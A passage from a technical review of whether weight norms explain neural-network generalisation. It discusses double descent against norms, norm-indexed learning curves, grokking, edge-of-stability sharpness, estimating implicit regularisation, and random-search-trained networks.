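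Dziugaite and colleagues use a support vector machine to explain why a norm can be informative about generalisation without causing it. The norm of the learned weights appears in the bound, although the predictions do not depend on it. The norm is small because the data have a wide margin and the algorithm searches for one. One should not expect the bound to stay informative after an intervention that breaks this link, such as the growing learning rate of Zhang and Louis. Zhang and Louis discuss a second objection, that a good measure ought to respond to the choice of optimiser because optimisers affect generalisation. They agree, but only where the optimiser also changes the predictions.

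These replies defend the theorems better than they defend the norm-based explanation of generalisation. When a bound is vacuous, its proof gives no evidence about why a particular network generalises, as Jiang and colleagues point out, so the case for the explanation must rest on how the bound varies. The explanation also attributes low test error to gradient descent keeping the norm small. If a different optimiser changes the path norm by a factor of a million and leaves the test error almost the same, the path norm cannot determine the error over that range. Another norm might still do so, or the path norm might matter only above a certain size.

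One could test the causal claim more directly by adding the norm to the training loss as a penalty. Jiang and colleagues argue that a negative result would be hard to interpret, because the penalty may make the loss harder to minimise, and it would be redundant if training already keeps the norm small.

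## Experiments that vary the norm or replace gradient descent, 2022 onward

Correlations across trained networks cannot settle whether the norm matters for generalisation. More direct experiments change either the scale of the initial weights, the step size or the training algorithm. A simpler step is to plot the familiar test error curves against a norm instead of the parameter count.

### Test error plotted against a norm

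Test error often shows double descent as a model gains parameters. It falls, rises to a peak where the model can only just fit the training data, and then falls again. *From Approximation to Emergence* attributes the peak largely to variance. Near the peak, almost no parameter settings fit the data exactly, and those that do need very large weights to reproduce the noise. Adding parameters makes more exact fits possible, including some with smaller weights.

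In *The φ Curve*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) derived formulas for the norm and error of random-feature models, which pass the input through $p$ fixed random units and fit only the output weights. The table applies these formulas to the exact fit with the smallest $\ell_2$ norm, or to the least-squares fit if no exact fit exists. There are 100 examples, and the true rule depends equally on 200 directions. The signal has variance 1 and the noise has variance 0.1. The error excludes the noise in the test labels.

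| Random features | Squared norm of the weights | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.37 | 1.60 |
| 65 | 0.85 | 2.11 |
| 90 | 5.15 | 6.40 |
| 110 | 6.60 | 6.60 |
| 340 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 1,000 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Beyond 100 features, the error is linear in the squared norm (in this example the two are equal), and both fall as the model grows. Below 100 features the error only rises, because no direction matters more than any other. When a few directions matter most, the error follows the classical U-shape. Plotted against the norm, the error has no second descent, because adding parameters past the threshold moves the model back towards smaller norms.

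However, the norm does not determine the error. Models with 65 and 340 features have the same norm, but the smaller one has 2.5 times the error. In the random-feature setting, the overparameterised model always has the lower error at equal norm. In linear regression with equally important coordinates, where the number of examples varies instead of the number of features, the formulas give the underparameterised model the lower error. If the true weights have a squared length of 10 and the noise variance is 1, a squared norm of 20 corresponds to an error of 10.0 when examples outnumber coordinates and 11.7 when they do not.

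A smaller norm can also mean a higher error. In the same regression, the overparameterised minimum-norm fit has its lowest error, 5.3, when its squared norm is 9, and solutions with smaller norms miss too much of the signal. With the optimal $\ell_2$ penalty, the error is exactly 10 minus the squared norm, so it falls as the norm grows.

Wang and colleagues also trained two-layer networks on 4,000 MNIST digits with 20% of the labels corrupted, varying the width and repeating each run ten times. The Frobenius norm and the spectral complexity kept growing with width, so double descent remained when they plotted the test loss against either. The distance from initialisation fell only slightly past the threshold and eventually seemed to rise again. Only the path norm behaved like the norm in the random-feature theory, growing up to the threshold and then shrinking. Past the threshold, the test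 loss rose almost linearly with the path norm. The pattern also held with 10% and 30% of the labels corrupted. The experiments covered one kind of small network on one dataset, and Wang and colleagues do not claim that any norm is the best measure of capacity.

An explicit penalty can also produce double descent, through a different mechanism. For multilayer networks with a path-norm penalty, *The Mathematical Theory of Double Descent as Shrinkage, not Overfitting* attributes the rise in error to a penalty that shrinks the network too much. The second descent begins when the penalty drops back down.

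### Learning curves with the norm as a clock

The norm normally grows during training on a classification loss, so it can also measure progress. D'Amico, Bocchi and Negri (2026), in *Implicit bias produces neural scaling laws in learning curves*, began with a linear classifier that learns from examples labelled by another, hidden linear classifier, with $\alpha$ times as many examples as weights. For each norm $\lambda$, they calculated the test error of the weights that minimise the logistic loss at that norm. As the norm of a single classifier grew during ordinary gradient descent, its test error stayed close to the value calculated for each norm.

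Test error is lowest at an intermediate norm. At very small norms, the classifier is the sum of the inputs multiplied by their labels (Hebbian learning), and at infinite norm it is the maximum-margin separator. At a norm proportional to $\alpha$, the test error matches that of the Bayes-optimal predictor, the best that any method can achieve from the same data. For large $\alpha$, classical calculations give errors of about $0.44/\alpha$ for the Bayes-optimal predictor and $0.50/\alpha$ for the maximum-margin separator, so continuing to train towards the largest margin raises the error by about an eighth, even though the data are perfectly separable.

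D'Amico and colleagues found similar curves in convolutional networks, ResNets and vision transformers trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 without weight decay. They used the spectral complexity of Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky as the norm. For a given architecture and dataset, networks trained on different numbers of examples $P$ followed the same curve at first,

$$\text{test error}=k_1\lambda^{-\gamma_1}+q_1,$$

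and each left it at a norm that depended on $P$. Plotting the error against training time did not reveal this common curve. The norm with the lowest test error grew as a power of $P$, and combining the two laws recovers the well-known power-law decline of test error with more data. The 2026 version reports that the laws survive other norms, other training algorithms and moderate weight decay, although the exponents change. A linear classifier trained on squared error did not follow them.

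In these curves, a larger norm goes with a lower error, both early in training and across training sets. Nagarajan and Kolter had cited the growth of spectral norms with sample size as evidence against the spectral bounds. The learning curves show that this growth is regular and predictable, but that does not make the bounds any smaller.

### Delayed generalisation

In 2022, Alethea Power and colleagues reported that small transformers trained on some of the entries in modular arithmetic tables could fit those entries long before they generalised to the rest. They called this grokking. For division modulo 97, training accuracy was nearly perfect within 1,000 steps, but accuracy on the missing entries took almost a million steps to reach that level. They also found that weight decay greatly reduced the amount of data needed to generalise.

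Ziming Liu, Eric Michaud and Max Tegmark tested whether the weight norm causes the delay (*Omnigrok*, 2022). They multiplied the initial weights by a constant and trained with weak weight decay. With large initial weights, a network trained on 1,000 MNIST digits also fitted the training data first and generalised much later, which does not happen with initial weights of ordinary size. On modular addition, holding the norm at a smaller fixed value almost removed the delay.

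Their explanation is that the training loss is close to zero at every norm above some level, while the test loss is lowest in an intermediate range. A network that starts with a large norm fits the data quickly, and after that only weight decay changes the weights, shrinking them exponentially. If every step shrinks them by one part in 100,000 and the norm has to fall by a factor of 3 to reach that range, this takes about 110,000 steps.

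Kaifeng Lyu, Jikai Jin and colleagues proved in 2023 that this mechanism can work for homogeneous networks. With initial weights of scale $\alpha$ and weight decay $\lambda$, gradient flow stays near the solution of a kernel method until just before time $(\ln\alpha)/\lambda$, because large weights have to move only a little, relative to their size, to fit the data. Shortly after that time, it reaches a KKT point of the minimum-norm or maximum-margin problem. When the true rule depends on only a few coordinates, for example, this later solution generalises better and the test error drops sharply. They also constructed data for which the kernel solution generalises better, so test accuracy starts high and collapses late in training even though the norm is falling.

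In 2023 Tanishq Kumar, Blake Bordelon and colleagues showed that grokking can occur without a falling weight norm, using a two-layer network trained on polynomial regression by plain gradient descent without weight decay. They propose that the network first behaves like a linear model in its initial features and changes those features only later. Large initial weights lengthen this early phase, which would explain why scaling them up delays generalisation even if the norm itself is not responsible.

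Arithmetic precision also affects grokking. Lucas Prieto and colleagues showed in 2025 that, without regularisation, rounding in the softmax can make the training loss exactly zero, which stops learning. In 32-bit arithmetic, this happens once the correct class's score exceeds the others by about 17. With a softmax variant that avoids the rounding, their networks grokked without weight decay. Weight decay may therefore sometimes help by keeping the scores from growing too large rather than by selecting a small-norm solution.

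### Step size, norm and sharpness

The theorems that link gradient descent to small norms mostly assume very small steps. Larger steps favour flat minima. As in least squares, gradient descent with step size $\eta$ cannot settle at a minimum whose sharpness exceeds $2/\eta$, where sharpness is the largest eigenvalue of the training loss's matrix of second derivatives at that minimum.

*Conflicting Biases at the Edge of Stability* (2025) examines how gradient descent's bias toward low sharpness interacts with its bias toward small norms. When the step size is below $2/s_0$, where $s_0$ is the sharpness of the solution that gradient flow would reach, gradient descent ends close to that solution. Above this critical value, increasing the step size lowers the final sharpness but raises the norm of the weights. In some settings the test loss was lowest at an intermediate step size, where the network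 had neither the smallest norm nor the lowest sharpness.

The matrix-factorisation example with one measurement shows why low norm and low sharpness can conflict. The model has coefficients $\beta_1=w_1^2$ and $\beta_2=w_2^2$, and is trained on a single example that requires $2\beta_1+\beta_2=2$, with half the squared error as the loss. The squared norm of the weights is $\beta_1+\beta_2$, and the sharpness of an exact fit is $4(4\beta_1+\beta_2)$.

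| Exact fit $(\beta_1,\beta_2)$ | Squared norm | Sharpness | Largest stable step size | Test error if the truth is $(0.5,1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(1,0)$ | 1 | 16 | 0.125 | 1.25 |
| $(0.5,1)$ | 1.5 | 12 | 0.167 | 0 |
| $(0,2)$ | 2 | 8 | 0.25 | 1.25 |

The test error here is the mean squared error on new inputs with independent coordinates of variance 1. Gradient flow from tiny weights finds the fit $(1,0)$. A step size above 0.125 makes this fit unstable and forces the weights towards flatter fits with larger norms. The flattest fit has the same test error as the smallest-norm fit. *Conflicting Biases at the Edge of Stability* proves that, for diagonal linear networks such as this one, neither the preference for small norms nor the preference for flatness alone minimises the test error on a simple regression task. The best step size depends on the true function, so practitioners cannot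 use the result to choose one.

For two-layer ReLU networks, flatness itself limits a kind of norm. Rotem Mulayoff, Tomer Michaeli and Daniel Soudry showed in 2021 that if gradient descent with step size $\eta$ can settle at an exact fit $f$ with one input, then

$$\int |f''(x)|\,g(x)\,dx\;\le\;\frac1\eta-\frac12.$$

Without the weight $g$, the left side is the total change of slope, which is the main part of the representation cost that Savarese and colleagues derived. The weight depends on the training inputs and shrinks to zero at the edges of their range, so a large step size constrains the function in the middle of the data but hardly at all near the edges.

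*Generalization Below the Edge of Stability* (2025) extends the analysis of this weighted path norm to higher dimensions, where most of the data can lie near a boundary. For inputs spread evenly over a ball, the constraint still implies generalisation, but the number of examples needed grows very quickly with the dimension. On a sphere, a hyperplane can separate any single training point from the rest, so a hidden unit can be active on that point alone. Such a unit adds little to the sharpness because the loss averages over all $n$ examples, and a stable network can therefore memorise the data using one unit per point. If the inputs lie near a few low-dimensional subspaces, the guarantee depends on the dimension of those subspaces instead.

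### Estimating the hidden penalty

All these results start with a candidate bias and look for its effects. Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, worked in the other direction and estimated the penalty from a trained network. They assumed that the final weights $\theta$ minimise the training loss plus some unknown penalty $\mathcal R$. At such a minimum the gradients cancel:

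$$-\nabla\mathcal L(\theta)=\nabla\mathcal R(\theta).$$

The left side is computable, so one can choose a family of penalties and fit its parameters by least squares. For $\mathcal R=\frac\lambda2\|\theta\|_2^2$, the only unknown is $\lambda$, and each weight gives one equation. A variant compares each training step with the step the full-batch gradient would have produced.

The method recovered known $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ penalties, and the quadratic penalty that early stopping induces in linear regression. That penalty has a simple form. Gradient flow that starts at zero and stops at time $t$ gives the same weights as a penalty of

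$$\lambda(s)=\frac{s}{e^{st}-1}$$

on each direction of curvature $s$. At $t=10$ this is 0.095 for $s=0.01$ but only 0.00005 for $s=1$, so early stopping mainly holds back the directions that the data determine poorly. In deep networks, Rudoler and colleagues estimated how strongly dropout acts like an $\ell_2$ penalty and found that this varied with the dropout rate and the architecture. As a check, one can retrain without dropout, add the estimated penalty and see whether the same network results. A good match between the gradients is not enough by itself.

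The estimate can miss a preference for small norm in the case that matters most for the norm-based explanation. At an exact fit under squared error, the loss gradient is zero, so the estimated penalty is zero too, even if gradient descent has found the smallest-norm solution among infinitely many exact fits. With classification losses, the gradient never quite reaches zero. Ji and Telgarsky proved that for smooth homogeneous networks it eventually aligns with the weights, so the method would estimate an $\ell_2$ penalty whose strength fades to zero.

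### Random weights in place of gradient descent

In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (2023), Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues tested whether networks found without gradient descent generalise worse, as they should if gradient descent is responsible for generalisation. Their simplest method, guess and check, redraws all the weights uniformly at random until the network classifies every training example correctly. Networks found this way reached test accuracy comparable to SGD's, as did those found by a search method that changes the weights without using gradients.

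Such a search has no preference for small weights. The squared norm of a million weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1 varies by only about 0.1% from one draw to the next. The margins can still differ, so the normalised margin might vary too, but the search does nothing to increase it. The experiments had to use very small training sets because the number of draws needed grows so fast with the number of examples. If a random network labelled two-class examples like independent coin flips, fitting 30 of them would take about a billion draws.

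Gon Buzaglo and colleagues gave a theoretical argument in 2024 for why random networks that fit the data might generalise. Suppose a fraction $q$ of all weight settings computes the true rule. A network with test error above $\varepsilon$ fits $n$ examples with probability at most $e^{-\varepsilon n}$. Among the random networks that fit, the expected share with test error above $\varepsilon$ is therefore at most $e^{-\varepsilon n}/q$, which shrinks exponentially as $n$ grows past $\ln(1/q)/\varepsilon$.

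The fraction $q$ can be surprisingly large when a narrow network computes the true rule, since a wide network can imitate a narrow one by setting the output weights of its spare units to zero. For example, a two-layer network might have 100 inputs, 1,000 hidden units and weights that are −1, 0 or 1, with 5 hidden units enough to compute the true rule. Imitating the 5-unit network fixes 505 weights, plus one for each of the 995 spare units, for a total of 1,500. At $\varepsilon=0.1$, about 16,500 examples are then needed, compared with 1.1 million if all 101,000 weights had to be fixed. The argument counts the weights that must be fixed and uses no norm.

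Amit Peleg and Matthias Hein (2024) compared networks found by random search with networks trained by SGD, all of which fit small training sets perfectly. Greater width improved generalisation under SGD but not under random search, so they attributed this benefit to SGD. Greater depth worsened generalisation by similar amounts in both kinds of network, which suggests that the architecture is the cause.

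*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) proves a similar result for width in matrix factorisation. As the factors become wider, guess and check gets worse at predicting the missing entries, until it does no better than chance. This happens because the entries of a product of very wide random matrices behave like independent random numbers, so the observed entries carry no information about the missing ones. Gradient descent from small weights avoids this because it tends towards low-rank solutions at any width.

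Guess and check improves here as the factorisation becomes deeper, the opposite of what Peleg and Hein measured. A product of many random matrices is close to rank 1, which helps because the matrix to be recovered has low rank. For example, a rank-1 2-by-2 matrix with three entries equal to 1 must have 1 as its fourth. An architecture's bias towards very simple functions need not suit image classification, which may be why depth hurt in Peleg and Hein's experiments.
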